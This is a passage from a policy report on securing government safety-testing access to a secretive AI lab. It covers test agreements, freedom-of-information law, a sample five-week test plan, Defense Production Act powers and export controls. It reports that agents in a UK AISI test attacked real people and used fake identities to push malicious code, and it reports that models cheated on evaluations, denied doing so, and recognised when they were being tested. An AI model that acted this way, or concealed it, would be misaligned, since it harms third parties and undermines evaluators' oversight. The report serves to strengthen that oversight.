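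Because the lab's computers process every question, testers can't use classified material unless the government has approved those machines for it. Cleared testers can still judge the answers to unclassified questions. Secure enclaves might eventually solve this problem. These are sealed areas of a computer that let two parties work together without seeing each other's data. Charnock and colleagues think enclaves need to become more efficient and less burdensome first.

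The agreement also has to settle how to contain the model. On 28 July 2026, UK AISI's security team noticed unusual data leaving its research systems during a routine hacking test. According to AISI's *Incident Report* (2026), the institute had given the agents internet access and switched off the developers' cyber filters, both common practice. In 10 of 122 runs, agents took 19 unsanctioned actions against real people and organizations. Anthropic's Mythos 5 was responsible for 17. One agent invented several identities to try to persuade the maintainer of an open-source project to accept malicious code, but the maintainer refused.

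AISI stopped the runs within about an hour of the alert, but the behavior had begun three days earlier. AISI is now adding live monitoring of tests and requires staff to justify internet access. A similar episode would be especially harmful to SSI, since it could reveal a model that nobody knew existed. A test on SSI's premises should run without internet access, with copies of any software the agents need, and either side should be able to stop it immediately.

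### How long the test lasts

Charnock and colleagues found that outside testers usually get days rather than weeks of access. AISI and Apollo Research had less than a week with Claude Sonnet 4.5 in 2025. The longest continuous access one developer gave before release was between two and three weeks, according to Future of Life Institute's *Pre-deployment External Safety Testing* (2025).

A lab may want to keep a test short because it ties up staff and can delay a launch. Testing would still tie up SSI's staff, but SSI has no launch to delay, so an institute can reasonably ask for more time than Anthropic gave it. To limit any delay to research, testers can start on a late checkpoint and test the finished model during the 14-day wait proposed earlier.

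The agreement should count only the days on which testers can use the model, so that two weeks of broken connections don't use up half of a month-long test.

### Who sees the result

After the 2024 tests, the institutes published long reports, although AISI did not publish its biology findings on Claude. Specialists from the NSA and CISA also read records of o1's attempts at hacking tasks and commented on the model's strengths and limits.

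SSI would not want its rivals to read the test report, so it will ask to restrict it to a short list of named readers, and the institute has good reason to agree. The lab could check a draft for factual errors and mark trade secrets for removal, but the testers should decide the conclusions. Some months later, the two sides could publish a single sentence confirming that a test took place.

They also need to decide whether the results can go to another country's institute. The lab should not assume that CAISI controls this, because more senior officials may overrule an institute's promise to share results or withhold them. In September 2026 the White House's Office of the National Cyber Director reportedly asked OpenAI and Anthropic to keep new models from British testers until American officials had reviewed them (Kelly (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models*, citing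 Politico).

### Keeping secrets under freedom-of-information law

Anyone can ask an American or British government body for its records, so a lab's lawyers will want to know what a journalist or a rival could obtain. That depends on who created the information.

In the United States, Exemption 4 of the Freedom of Information Act covers trade secrets and confidential commercial information that an agency obtains from someone else. The Supreme Court read the exemption broadly in *Food Marketing Institute v. Argus Leader Media* (2019), holding that information counts as confidential at least where its owner keeps it private and gives it to the government under an assurance of privacy. The agreement should therefore give that assurance in writing. Under a 1987 executive order, agencies must normally warn a company before releasing such material, so that it can object.

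This exemption protects a training summary that SSI gives to CAISI. It gives less protection to a score that CAISI's staff calculate, because CAISI did not obtain the score from SSI. The best remedy is probably a cooperative research and development agreement, a type of contract that federal laboratories often sign with companies. The law lets a laboratory withhold, for up to five years, results produced under such an agreement if they would have counted as confidential had the company supplied them. Officials can also refuse to release properly classified findings. None of these exemptions lets an agency withhold information from Congress.

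AISI is part of the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology, so Britain's Freedom of Information Act 2000 applies to it. Section 41 protects information that the department received from someone else in confidence, and officials who rely on it don't have to apply the act's general public interest test. AISI's own findings fit that section badly, so to withhold them the department would have to rely on section 43 (commercial interests) or section 24 (national security). Both require officials to weigh secrecy against the public interest in disclosure, and the Information Commissioner can overrule them.

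The simplest protection is for testers to take very little material away from the lab. An American agency generally has no duty to release documents that its staff only read there. British law also covers information that someone else holds on a department's behalf, so a British agreement should state that the lab keeps its records for its own purposes.

### What follows a bad result

The published tests mostly led to voluntary fixes to products on sale. SSI has no product on sale, so it would have less reason to hurry, and a finding that its model can break out of a test environment may have no quick fix.

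The mildest term would require the lab to reply to the test results in writing within, say, ten working days, state what it will change, and allow a retest. A stronger one would have the lab keep automated systems from using the model until the model passes. The institute could also send certain results to a named senior official, whether or not the lab agrees with them. A lab will resist the hold on use most, since it could stop the company's main work, and an institute may have to leave it out of a first agreement. But even a written reply helps, because it gives the next team of testers something to check.

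Both sides should also agree in advance on what counts as a bad result. In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) reran AISI's July test in simulation and found that Mythos 5 frequently reasoned, on invalid grounds, that the people it was attacking were part of the simulation. It also often attacked in situations where, when asked directly, it said that doing so would harm real people. They recommend that evaluators treat bad behavior as important evidence even when a model believes it is in a simulation. A lab that has not accepted this beforehand will almost certainly use the model's belief as an excuse.

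### How either side can leave

Voluntary testing can end without anyone announcing it. Anthropic withheld Mythos 5.1 from AISI, the first time it had left the institute out of pre-release tests (Kelly (2026), in *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body*). Neither side has said the relationship is over, according to eWeek. Anthropic had also paused some outside hacking tests after the July incident.

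People noticed because Mythos 5.1 went on to launch. If SSI skipped a test, no launch would reveal it. A missed test date should therefore count as notice that the lab is leaving the agreement, unless both sides have agreed to postpone.

A lab will probably be less willing to join if leaving is difficult. A notice period of 30 days, during which any test under way continues, seems reasonable. Confidentiality should continue after the agreement ends, and the institute should delete what it no longer needs, but it should be free to tell the named official that the lab has left. The institute also needs to be able to withdraw. If a lab limits a test so much that the result would be falsely reassuring, the testers should stop and record why.

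### How access fails in practice

A lab can sign all of this and the test can still be worthless, sometimes through nobody's fault.

The testers may have an older checkpoint than the one the lab's staff use. The clearest sign is access logs that show staff using a model whose fingerprint the testers have never seen. If the lab won't show the logs, the testers have to rely on weaker signs, such as a supposedly advanced model that scores no better than last year's public ones.

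If testers have too few days, their report will list problems they noticed but had no time to fix, or results from a single run. In the o1 test, staff ran the full set, found remaining faults, fixed some of them and ran everything again, which a team with three days could not do. Rare behavior is also easy to miss in a short test. If a model breaks the rules in one run out of 20, there is a 60% chance that it will break none in ten runs. It takes about 60 runs to bring that chance down to 5%.

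Testers may also make too little effort to draw out what a model can do. AISI limits some tests to 2.5 million tokens (the short pieces of text that models read and write) so that it can compare models over time, and it warns that this understates their ability. On its simulated networks it allows 100 million, and scores were still rising at that limit. Testers can check for this problem by doubling the token budget. If the score jumps, they haven't yet measured the model's full ability.

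The model may behave differently because it recognizes a test. In April 2026 an agent that AISI had sealed in a test environment identified AISI by name and worked out who one of its human operators was, according to UK AISI's *Updates on AISI's work*. AISI and Anthropic disagree about whether newer models behaved better than Mythos 5 because of improved training or because they knew they were being evaluated (XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026)). If the two organizations with the best access can't settle that, a short test at SSI won't either. But testers on the premises can compare the model's behavior in tests with records of its daily work, where it has less reason to suspect a test.

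Cheating can distort scores in the other direction, making a model look more able than it is. UK AISI's *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations* reports that every model checked for cheating tried it at least some of the time. Asking the models about it did not work, because they did not reliably admit it and described it as wrong less than half the time. A high score therefore deserves little trust unless someone has read the records behind it.

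The easiest failure to spot afterward is that the institute's findings changed nothing at the lab. The lab sends no written reply, and the same weakness turns up in the next test. If the institute can't say who at the lab read its report, the lab probably didn't act on it.

### A five-week test on the lab's premises

Suppose the hypothetical lab expects to finish training its model on 30 April, and four CAISI testers arrive on 10 April. The lab gives them a room, terminals and one engineer as a contact. The model runs on the lab's computers, and the simulated networks it will attack run on a separate machine with no internet connection.

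In week 1 (10–16 April), the testers take the newest checkpoint and record its fingerprint. They run the model on 20 practice problems, read the records and find that it often fails because it mishandles one of its tools. The engineer helps them fix that.

**Week 2 (17–23 April).** They attempt each of the 100 hacking problems five times, with up to 50 million tokens per attempt, for a maximum of 25 billion tokens. They also attempt each of two simulated networks ten times, at 100 million tokens per attempt, which adds 2 billion. At an assumed $2 per million tokens, the week's computing costs up to $54,000. The checkpoint solves 52 of the 100 hacking problems.

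**Week 3 (24–30 April).** Two testers check the records for cheating and strike out three of the 52 successes. The others give the model 60 ordinary office tasks in which breaking a rule would save time. In the evenings they read the lab's own test results and compare them with their own.

**Week 4 (1–7 May).** Training has ended, and the 14-day wait begins. The testers record the finished model's fingerprint and repeat the week 2 tests for another $54,000. Excluding solutions that relied on cheating, the model solves 63 problems. This is above the agreement's milestone of 60, but another set of 100 similar problems could easily have given a score five points higher or lower. The testers therefore double the token limit on the hacking problems, at a cost of up to $100,000, and the score rises to 71.

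**Week 5 (8–14 May).** The testers rerun the tests that gave doubtful results and write their report. The lab gets two days to correct factual errors and mark confidential information. On 14 May the lab's managers meet the testers and agree in writing to keep the model away from automated systems until the lab has tightened control of the weights. They also agree to a retest in June. Staff may use the model by hand from 15 May.

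The lab supplies the computing for the whole test, worth up to $208,000, which is about half of what METR used in its OpenAI inquiry. The test also takes 20 person-weeks from CAISI and most of one engineer's time for five weeks. The lab's researchers wait two weeks for the new model and keep using the old one in the meantime.

The example is a favorable case for CAISI, because everything works by the second week and the lab accepts the result. If the lab had refused to limit automated use, the testers would still have learned that the model passed the milestone. If it had offered only the April checkpoint and three working days, they would have recorded a score below 60 and reported no cause for concern.

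### A checklist for real access

A lab may have good reasons for falling short on one or two of these rows. But if the institute tests the wrong model, or has no time to bring out the right one's abilities, the results give false reassurance whatever else the lab provides.

| Ask about | Real access | Nominal access |
|---|---|---|
| The model | The strongest copy in use at the lab, with a recorded fingerprint | "A recent version" |
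| Safeguards | A version that doesn't refuse dangerous requests | Only the version that refuses |
| Reasoning | The full written reasoning | A summary, or none |
| Time | Several weeks, counting only days when the model was usable | A few days, including setup |
| Effort | Testers raise the budget until scores level off and read the records | One run at a low fixed limit |
| Documents | The lab's own test results and records of daily use | A slide presentation |
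| The report | Testers write the conclusions, and the lab marks secrets | The lab approves the conclusions |
| Bad results | A written reply by a fixed date, then a retest | A promise to consider them |
| The next test | A date or event already agreed, with a missed test counting as leaving | Whenever the lab next invites them |

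## Using the Defense Production Act if the lab refuses

If SSI turned down every offer, officials who still wanted to see its model would need a law that could compel the company. The obvious candidate is the Defense Production Act, which Congress passed in 1950, early in the Korean War, so that the president could make factories fill military orders first. The Biden administration used it in 2024 to make AI developers report on models in training, and the Trump administration threatened Anthropic with it in February 2026. The act would probably get an agency plenty of documents from a lab like SSI, but it is much less likely to get testers access to the model.

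### The sections that matter

Under section 101, the president can issue priority orders, which require a company to accept a government contract that promotes the national defense and to perform it before other work. The president can also allocate materials, services and facilities. The Congressional Research Service's *The DPA Modernization Act of 2026* (2026) adds that the president must first find the material scarce, critical and impossible to obtain otherwise without real hardship in the civilian market. The statute applies that condition to controlling a material's general distribution to civilians, so an order to one lab for one service probably wouldn't have to meet it.

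Section 705, titled *Investigations; records; reports; subpoenas; right to counsel* in the U.S. Code, lets the president demand information and reports, take sworn testimony, and inspect a person's "books, records, and other writings, premises or property". The demand must be necessary or appropriate to carrying out the Act. Since 2003, carrying it out has expressly included studying whether American industry can support the national defense. Officials must first define the inquiry's scope and purpose and make sure that no federal agency already has adequate data.

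If a company defies a subpoena, a federal district court can order it to testify or produce documents, and can punish further refusal as contempt. Anyone who willfully disobeys section 705 also risks a fine of up to $10,000, up to a year in prison, or both. Officials who leak information they received in confidence face the same penalties.

Section 708 lets companies make voluntary agreements with the president's approval and gives them a defense against antitrust suits over what they do under the agreement. The president could start this process for AI labs that wanted to share warnings or pause training together, but must first find that conditions "may pose a direct threat to the national defense or its preparedness programs". The Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission then review any agreement. Trump made a finding in those words on 11 June 2026, in a memorandum to Defense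 Secretary Pete Hegseth about munitions, according to The Jerusalem Post's *Donald Trump invokes defense production act, citing limited capacity, supply chains*. Section 708 can't force SSI to join an agreement, so it is more useful for making an offer than for responding to a refusal.

### What is in force in December 2026

Under section 717, most of the Act expires unless Congress renews it. Congress has done so at least 53 times, according to the budget watchdog Taxpayers for Common Sense, but its latest extensions have been short. The Act lapsed in October 2025. In November, Congress revived it until 30 January 2026, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Reauthorizing the Defense Production Act* (2025), and in December it extended the Act to 30 September. A stopgap funding law then extended it to 11 December 2026 (Congressional Record, 2026). Trump signed that law on 2 September,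 according to GovConWire's *New CR Blocks New Defense Production Starts*.

On 7 December, every section described above was in force, but most were due to expire four days later. Rosenberg (2026) reported that day in *Congress Struggles to Finalize a Plan to Avert a Shutdown* that Senate leaders wanted one large year-end package, while House leaders preferred a separate funding bill. The Senate's package might include the annual defense policy bill, and last December's version of that bill renewed the Act. Another short extension seems the most likely outcome, but an official planning a demand should check the expiry date first.

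The Congressional Research Service lists four provisions of the Act that don't expire, including sections 707 and 708. Section 707 protects a company from liability for obeying an order under the Act. If an investor sued SSI for breaking a promise to keep its research secret by giving documents to the government under an order, section 707 would help SSI defend itself.

If the rest of the Act lapses, agencies can't place new priority-rated contracts, though existing ones continue, according to Haynes Boone's *Defense Production Act Lapse Effects on Rated Contracts and Orders*. Section 705 may last longer. It lets the president demand information while the Act is in effect "and for a period of two years thereafter", which would extend the power to December 2028. But section 717 ends nearly everything in that part of the Act, and its exceptions don't include section 705. SSI's lawyers could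 argue that the power expires with the rest, and the government could answer that the two-year clause would then mean nothing. The government's reading seems better, but SSI could use the dispute to delay.

A separate clause, in section 706, preserves lawsuits over violations from before an expiry. It wouldn't help an official who wrote to SSI on 8 December and gave it 30 days to reply, because SSI would not have violated anything by the expiry on the 11th.

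The House Financial Services Committee approved a longer renewal, H.R. 7688, by 41 votes to 0 in April. The bill would extend the Act to September 2031 but allow priority orders, including any to a lab, only in response to a declared national emergency, natural disaster or public health emergency. As of August, nobody had introduced a matching bill in the Senate.

### The 2023 order and the 2024 reporting proposal

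Executive Order 14110, which President Biden signed on 30 October 2023, directed the Commerce Department to use the Act to collect information from companies developing, or intending to develop, "dual-use foundation models", meaning large general-purpose models that could pose a serious risk to security, the economy or public health. Companies had to describe their current and planned training, say who held the weights and how they protected them, and give the results of any red-team tests, in which testers attack a model to find its faults. Companies with very large computing clusters had to report those too.

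Commerce's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) sent a mandatory survey on 26 January 2024 to companies it had identified as developing such models. It could do this just 88 days after the order partly because the White House budget office had already cleared it to survey defense-related industries. Companies can ignore a federal questionnaire sent to ten or more people if it lacks this clearance, but an official who wrote only to SSI wouldn't need it.

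In September 2024 BIS proposed to replace this one-time survey with a regular rule, which the Federal Register's *Establishment of Reporting Requirements for the Development of Advanced Artificial Intelligence Models* (2024) sets out. A company would have to notify BIS every quarter if it had done either of two things or planned to do so within six months:

- train a model with more than 10^26 operations
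- acquire a computing cluster with a theoretical peak above 10^20 operations a second and very fast connections between its machines

At the H100's peak speed, it takes about 100,000 chips to reach the second threshold. A 90-day training run of 10^26 operations needs only about 32,000, so a lab would usually pass the training threshold first.

After a notification, BIS would send questions, and the company would have 30 days to answer them. It would get 14 days to fill gaps in its answers and seven days to clarify anything BIS didn't understand. A company that had reported once and then fallen below the thresholds would have to confirm that it was still below them for seven quarters before it could stop reporting.

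Commerce never finished the rule. AGORA's *Establishment of Reporting Requirements for the Development of Advanced Artificial Intelligence Models* (2024), an entry in a database of AI laws, still listed it as a proposal in November 2024, and Trump revoked Executive Order 14110 on 20 January 2025. The revocation ended Commerce's instructions to collect the reports but left in place section 705 and Executive Order 13603, the 2012 order that gives Commerce its power under that section. A commerce secretary could therefore send a similar survey without a new law, but would be unlikely to do so without the White House's agreement.

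### Whether the proposal would have covered SSI

The proposal did not mention release as a trigger. Suppose the hypothetical lab plans in the autumn to train a model from January to April, using 2×10^26 operations. It would have to notify BIS by 15 October, when the notice covering everything planned until 15 April is due. If BIS sent its questions within two weeks, the answers would arrive by late November. Commerce would know about the model more than a month before training began and more than eight months before the first partner company got access. If the lab canceled the August release, it would still have to report.

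The way BIS drafted its definitions would have helped cover a lab like SSI. BIS counted nonprofits as companies and set no minimum revenue, whereas the California and New York laws start at $500 million in annual revenue. It also counted later adjustments, such as learning from human feedback, as training, so a lab couldn't have claimed that it had finished training while it was still making them.

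A "covered U.S. person" was any U.S. citizen or permanent resident, any individual in the United States, or any organization formed under American law, including its foreign branches. SSI describes itself as an American company, so it would almost certainly have counted. Its Tel Aviv office would also have counted if it is a branch, but might not have if it is a separate Israeli company.

The rule would have been a light burden. BIS estimated that at most 15 companies exceeded the thresholds and that new respondents would spend a total of 5,000 hours a year complying. Divided among 15 companies, that is about 333 hours each, or eight weeks of one person's time, which even a lab of 50 people could manage.

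SSI might still have escaped in two ways. Nobody outside the company knows how much computation it has used, so it might not have trained anything above 10^26 operations. Or it might have notified BIS and then argued that the questions didn't apply, because they concerned models with at least tens of billions of parameters (weights) trained on broad data. A lab that had found a very different way to build AI could honestly argue this. An official writing a new demand could avoid the problem by asking about SSI's strongest model, whatever its design.

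### Documents, test results and the model

BIS's 2024 proposal would have had companies answer questions and report only the results of tests they had already done. BIS did not propose to run any company's model itself, and SSI could have truthfully replied that it had done no tests.

| What the agency wants | Section 705 (information) | Section 101 (priority orders) |
|---|---|---|
| Existing documents, including test results | Yes | No need for it |
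| Sworn answers from the lab's managers | Yes | No |
| New tests by the lab's own staff | Doubtful | Possible, as a service under contract |
| Government testers using the model at the lab | Arguable, and untried | Arguable, but the lab has a strong ground for refusing |
| A copy of the weights | Very doubtful | Very doubtful |

Sworn testimony may be the most valuable item in the table. Under section 705, an agency could question Sutskever or Levy under oath, with a lawyer present, about whether SSI has a trained model, whether its staff use it every day, what it can do and who outside the company has tried it. The agency wouldn't need access to the model to get these answers. It could also easily demand documents, although a company can keep the originals if it provides certified copies.

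A demand for new tests is harder to defend. The president can "require such reports", and an official could argue that this covers a report on a model's hacking ability even if the lab has to run an experiment to write it. SSI would answer that a report describes what a company already knows, and that the government can't use a reporting power to order research. It is unclear how a court would rule. Even without new tests, officials could ask for everything SSI knows about the model's abilities, which would probably include informal results and notes.

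Whether testers could use the model under section 705 depends on what counts as inspecting property. The section lets the president inspect property, and the weights are SSI's property. The government could argue that inspecting a model has to mean running it, since looking at billions of numbers reveals nothing. SSI could reply that a factory inspector may look at a machine but can't operate it for a month, and that a test with billions of tokens uses the lab's computers and electricity without payment. Section 705 also expressly lets courts compel testimony and documents but doesn't mention inspections, so the government would have to rely on section 706, which lets it ask a court for an order enforcing any provision of the Act. No agency is known to have used section 705 to run a company's AI model.

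Under section 101, the government could try to buy access by placing a priority-rated order for, say, four weeks of supervised testing at a fair price. SSI would have to accept the order and put it ahead of other work. CAISI would probably need the Defense Department or the Department of Homeland Security to place the order, since both already have that authority.

Commerce's own rules are the main obstacle. They let a supplier reject a rated order for something it doesn't supply, or for something it makes only for its own use if it has filled no orders for it in the past two years. That describes SSI's model almost exactly. If SSI had sold access to even one outsider, the second ground would be weaker, which is another reason to ask who has used the model. Commerce could change the rules or issue an allocation order, but a judge would notice that it had done so for a single company.

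### The Pentagon's threat against Anthropic

The Trump administration has come closest to using the Act's stronger powers on an AI company in its dispute with Anthropic, a Pentagon contractor.

The dispute was over Anthropic's limits on military use of its Claude models. According to the American Security Project, a think tank, scrutiny grew after reports that the military had used Claude in its January 2026 operation to capture Nicolás Maduro, then Venezuela's president. Hegseth told procurement officials to add a clause allowing "all legal use" to AI contracts. Anthropic refused to let its models be used for autonomous weapons or mass surveillance. Rozenshtein (2026) writes in *What the Defense Production Act Can and Can’t Do to Anthropic* that the company had held to these limits since it entered the defense market.

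Hegseth met Amodei on Tuesday, 24 February, and gave him until Friday to accept the Pentagon's terms. Bloomberg Law's *US Warns Anthropic to Allow Unrestricted Use of AI by Military* (2026), citing people familiar with the meeting, reported two threats. The Pentagon might declare Anthropic a supply-chain risk, a label meant for suppliers that could endanger military systems, or it might invoke the Defense Production Act to use the company's software without its agreement. Amodei pointed out that the threats contradicted each other, since one treated Claude as a danger and the other as essential.

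The next day Senators Elizabeth Warren and Andy Kim objected. In Bloomberg Law's *Anthropic Threat From Hegseth Faces Democratic Criticism* (2026), Warren says that Congress passed the Act to mobilize industry for national security, not as a tool to "extort American companies". The senators also warned that misuse would break the Act's bipartisan support, which it needs because it must be renewed regularly. Some experts told the Associated Press that using the Act this way would be unprecedented and open to legal challenge (Grantham-Philips, in *What to know about Defense Protection Act and the Pentagon’s Anthropic ultimatum*).

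Anthropic did not give in. On 27 February, Trump ordered all federal agencies to stop using its technology (Barnes 2026, *Trump Orders Government to Stop Using Anthropic After Pentagon Standoff*). The Pentagon designated the company a supply-chain risk, and by 2 March lawyers were discussing possible challenges to the designation (Wittes and Rozenshtein 2026, *The Pentagon Designates Anthropic as a Supply Chain Risk*). There is no public record of the government invoking the Defense Production Act against Anthropic, so no court has ruled on whether it could.

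The Pentagon had made two designations under different laws, and Anthropic challenged them in different courts. In August a federal court in California found that one was unconstitutional retaliation for the company's speech. On 25 September a federal appeals court upheld the other by two votes to one. The majority accepted the government's argument that Anthropic's ability to influence its models was a security risk. On 13 October Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic asks the full appeals court to rehear its Pentagon case* (2026). The law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer reported in *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026) that the appeals ruling still stood in mid-November.

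The dispute is an imperfect guide to what would happen with SSI. Hegseth wanted to use a finished product on his own terms, while CAISI would want to examine an unfinished one and give it back. The Pentagon's sanction also works by cutting off government sales, and SSI has none. It could affect SSI only through suppliers like Nvidia that also sell to the military, and that would be an extreme response to SSI declining a test.

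The August ruling does give officials a reason to write down why they are making a demand before any quarrel starts, and to use questions they would be willing to put to other labs. If SSI's founders publicly criticized the administration and a demand for the company's records arrived a week later, their lawyers would call it retaliation. The September ruling suggests that judges may defer to the government when it says an AI model is a security matter, but the vote was close and the case concerned the government's choice of its own suppliers, where officials usually have the most freedom.

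### Whether the Act's purpose covers a lab that sells nothing

Rozenshtein, whose analysis first appeared in Lawfare, thinks the legal answer under the Defense Production Act depends on what the government demands, and that the Act's ambiguities help both sides. He notes that Congress designed the Act's core powers for steel mills and tank factories.

In 2024 BIS justified its proposal by pointing out that defense manufacturers already use AI to steer aircraft and missiles, sift intercepted signals and detect cyberattacks. It said the government therefore needs to know how many companies are building strong models, how reliable those models are, whether thieves could steal them and what an enemy might do with them. Except for the number of companies, these concerns apply at least as well to SSI as to OpenAI.

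SSI's lawyers would reply that the company supplies nobody. They could argue that a study of whether industry can support the national defense would gain little from including a lab with no product, and that CAISI really wants to regulate safety, which Congress never mentioned. The government could reasonably answer the first argument by saying that a study of industry's capabilities can include what a company could supply if asked. The second argument is a greater threat to the government's case. Since 2024, judges have no longer had to accept an agency's reading of an unclear law, and the Supreme Court expects clear permission from Congress before agencies decide questions of great economic and political importance. A letter asking one lab about its models hardly raises such a question, but a standing program of compulsory testing for every frontier developer might.

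An official can reduce the risk by stating a purpose that matches the law. Assessing whether American industry can supply secure AI for defense, and whether adversaries could steal it, fits section 705 far better than checking that a model is safe. The stated purpose has to be true, and some useful questions, such as whether the model hides its intentions from its developers, fit that purpose less well than others.

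### Speech, searches and trade secrets

The First Amendment limits the government's power to make people speak. A subpoena for existing records raises few First Amendment problems, but a requirement to write an essay on a model's dangers raises more, particularly for a company in Palo Alto, which falls under the federal Ninth Circuit appeals court. In *NetChoice v. Bonta* (2024), that court blocked a California requirement that online companies assess in writing how their services might expose children to harmful content. The reports would have gone to the state and been protected from public disclosure, so a promise of confidentiality doesn't guarantee that a requirement will survive in court. Questions with factual answers, such as how many operations a run used or how many hacking problems the model solved, look much safer than requests for opinions.

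The Fourth Amendment, which limits searches, makes it easier for an agency to demand documents than to enter premises. Since *United States v. Morton Salt* (1950), courts have generally enforced an agency's demand for records if it is within the agency's authority, reasonably specific and relevant to the inquiry. Inspectors normally need a warrant to enter a business without the owner's consent, as the Supreme Court held in *Marshall v. Barlow's* (1978), a case about workplace safety inspections, though this warrant is easier to get than one in a criminal case. The exceptions are for industries with a long history of close regulation, such as liquor and firearms, and AI isn't one of them.

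SSI would care most about its trade secrets. The Act protects these more than SSI might expect. Leaking confidential information collected under section 705 is a crime, and the section probably also lets officials refuse freedom-of-information requests for it. In *Ruckelshaus v. Monsanto* (1984), the Supreme Court treated trade secrets as property and held that the government may have to pay if it discloses secrets it had promised by law to protect. SSI would therefore have a weak case against sharing its secrets in confidence. It would have a stronger claim for compensation if they got out, but the money would come years later and do little to make up for the loss.

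These objections are weakest against a demand for existing documents and strongest against an order to let testers use the model. If an agency put both in one letter, SSI would have a good reason to fight the whole letter in court, so the agency should send the demand for documents first, in its own letter.

### The steps against a refusing lab

The first step is a written request for voluntary access, with a deadline for the reply. The request gives the lab a last chance to cooperate, and a refusal would be evidence that the government had no easier way to get the information.

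The official then has to persuade BIS to act. CAISI has no powers under the Act, but it and BIS are both part of the Commerce Department, and a demand could name CAISI in its stated purpose so that CAISI staff can read the answers. Section 3(c) of Executive Order 14409 rules out compulsory licensing only under that section of the order, so it doesn't block a demand under a separate law. In practice, the White House would also have to agree. Trump's officials scrapped the Biden reporting scheme, and persuading them to revive part of it for one company might take longer than the legal work.

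BIS would next define the inquiry, check that no other agency has the information and send its questions. These should cover SSI's training runs above 10^26 operations in the past year and any planned for the next six months, the strongest model its staff use, any test results, how it protects the weights, and who outside the company has used any of its models. If SSI didn't answer, BIS would subpoena documents and testimony, and the Justice Department would then ask a federal court in northern California to enforce the subpoena.

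The table estimates how many days this would take. The time for answering and correcting the questionnaire comes from the 2024 proposal. The other figures are assumptions, and the table doesn't include time spent persuading the White House.

| Step | SSI answers | SSI fights and loses quickly | SSI fights and appeals |
|---|---|---|---|
| Define the inquiry and check other agencies | 30 | 30 | 60 |
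| Wait for answers | 30 | 30 | 30 |
| Corrections and clarifications | 21 | 0 | 0 |
| Subpoena | 0 | 14 | 30 |
| District court | 0 | 60 | 180 |
| Appeal | 0 | 0 | 365 |
| Obey the court's order | 0 | 14 | 30 |
| Total days | 81 | 148 | 695 |
| Growth in the lab's effective compute, at 30-fold a year | 2.1-fold | 4-fold | About 650-fold |

The last row uses the fastest growth rate from the discussion of triggers. Even if SSI lost quickly, its effective compute would have grown 4-fold by the time it handed over the documents, enough to trigger a new test under the earlier proposal. If it appealed, documents about the original model would be nearly two years old and almost worthless. A judge might refuse to let SSI delay while it appealed, which would help a good deal. The agency should word its demand to cover new models as SSI trains them, so that the answers don't go out of date during the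 lawsuit.

A $10,000 fine is trivial to a company that has raised billions of dollars, and so is the fine of as much as $200,000 that general sentencing law may allow for a company. The possibility of a year in prison for a manager who willfully disobeys is a much more serious threat. So is contempt of court, because a judge can keep raising daily fines until the company obeys.

If everything went well, the agency would have SSI's training plans, security measures and test results, and a transcript of the company's managers' sworn answers. It could tell whether SSI had a model worth testing and whether outsiders had used it. The documents might also reveal a danger serious enough to justify asking a court for an inspection. Without that court order, the agency still wouldn't have tested the model, which would remain on SSI's computers.

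The government might get more by negotiating before it sues. SSI's managers would rather not answer questions under oath, and the agency doesn't want a court to test its weak claim to the model. It could offer to withdraw most of the questions if SSI agreed to a five-week test on its own premises. The offer would be most persuasive after BIS sends its questions but before SSI pays lawyers to prepare a defense. Officials should still be willing to go through with the demand, because SSI's lawyers know that the Pentagon threatened to use the Act against Anthropic and then didn't.

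## Other American powers and proposed laws

If the Defense Production Act lapses on 11 December, or the White House won't let Commerce use it, officials could still try laws on exports, foreign investment, unfair business practices and federal purchasing. Most of these apply only when a company sends something abroad, takes foreign money, deals with consumers or sells to the government, and SSI does little of this. Congress can also subpoena a company directly. Several bills would require frontier labs to accept testing, though one of the strictest would apply only when a lab releases a model.

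### Export controls

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), which sent AI developers the 2024 survey, also issues export licenses under the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, which has no expiry date. Companies need a license to send certain goods, software and technical knowledge to certain countries. They may also need one to share controlled technology inside the United States with a foreign citizen who has no green card, because the rules treat this as an export to that person's home country.

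Export controls on advanced chips apply to whoever ships them abroad. Nvidia needs a license to send its best chips to China but not to ship them within the United States, so its deal with SSI probably doesn't require one. If SSI's new computers were in the United Arab Emirates, Nvidia or a cloud company would need a license, and Commerce could attach conditions about who used the computers.

A Biden administration rule of January 2025 would have required licenses to export the weights of unpublished models trained with more than 10^26 operations. In May 2025, the Trump administration announced that it would rescind the rule. But BIS can still notify a single company by letter that a particular item needs a license, as it did with Nvidia's best AI chips in 2022. Commerce's June 2026 directive to Anthropic showed that officials will use export controls on models too. SSI's secrecy leaves it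 more exposed than some other labs, since the rules generally don't cover published technology.

If BIS sent SSI a letter covering its strongest model, SSI would need a license before, for example, a Chinese citizen on its Palo Alto staff could work with the weights. The Tel Aviv office raises the same problem on a larger scale. BIS could grant the license on condition that CAISI tested the model first. Apart from foreign-investment review, no other power now in force gives officials as plausible a way to reach the model itself. SSI could avoid the condition by keeping the weights away from foreign staff, but that would hurt a company that chose its locations to recruit the best people.

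SSI would find such an export-control letter hard to fight in court. Congress exempted export-control decisions from the ordinary law on challenging agencies, which leaves mainly constitutional claims, such as retaliation for speech. This makes the power easy to abuse. It exists to keep technology from foreign rivals, so an official who used it mainly to obtain a safety test would be using a pretext. Some other labs might respond by no longer volunteering for tests.

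BIS can get documents more easily. Exporters must keep records of their exports for five years, even when they need no license, and BIS can inspect or subpoena those records. Technical exchanges between SSI's two offices probably count as exports. The records might show that SSI has a model and which foreign staff can use it, but they are unlikely to include everything SSI's researchers know about the model's abilities.

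### Foreign-investment review

The Committee on Foreign Investment in the United States, which the Treasury chairs, reviews deals that give foreigners a stake in American businesses. Its authority comes from section 721 of the Defense Production Act, one of the few sections that don't expire.

The committee can review any deal that gives a foreigner control of an American company. It can review smaller stakes only if the foreign investor gets a board seat, a say in important decisions or access to secret technical information, and only if the company deals in one of three things:

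- critical infrastructure
- sensitive personal data about Americans
- critical technologies, which mostly means technologies under export control

SSI runs no infrastructure and has no customers whose data it could hold. Whether its models count as critical technology depends largely on whether BIS controls them, so a letter from BIS could also widen this committee's reach.

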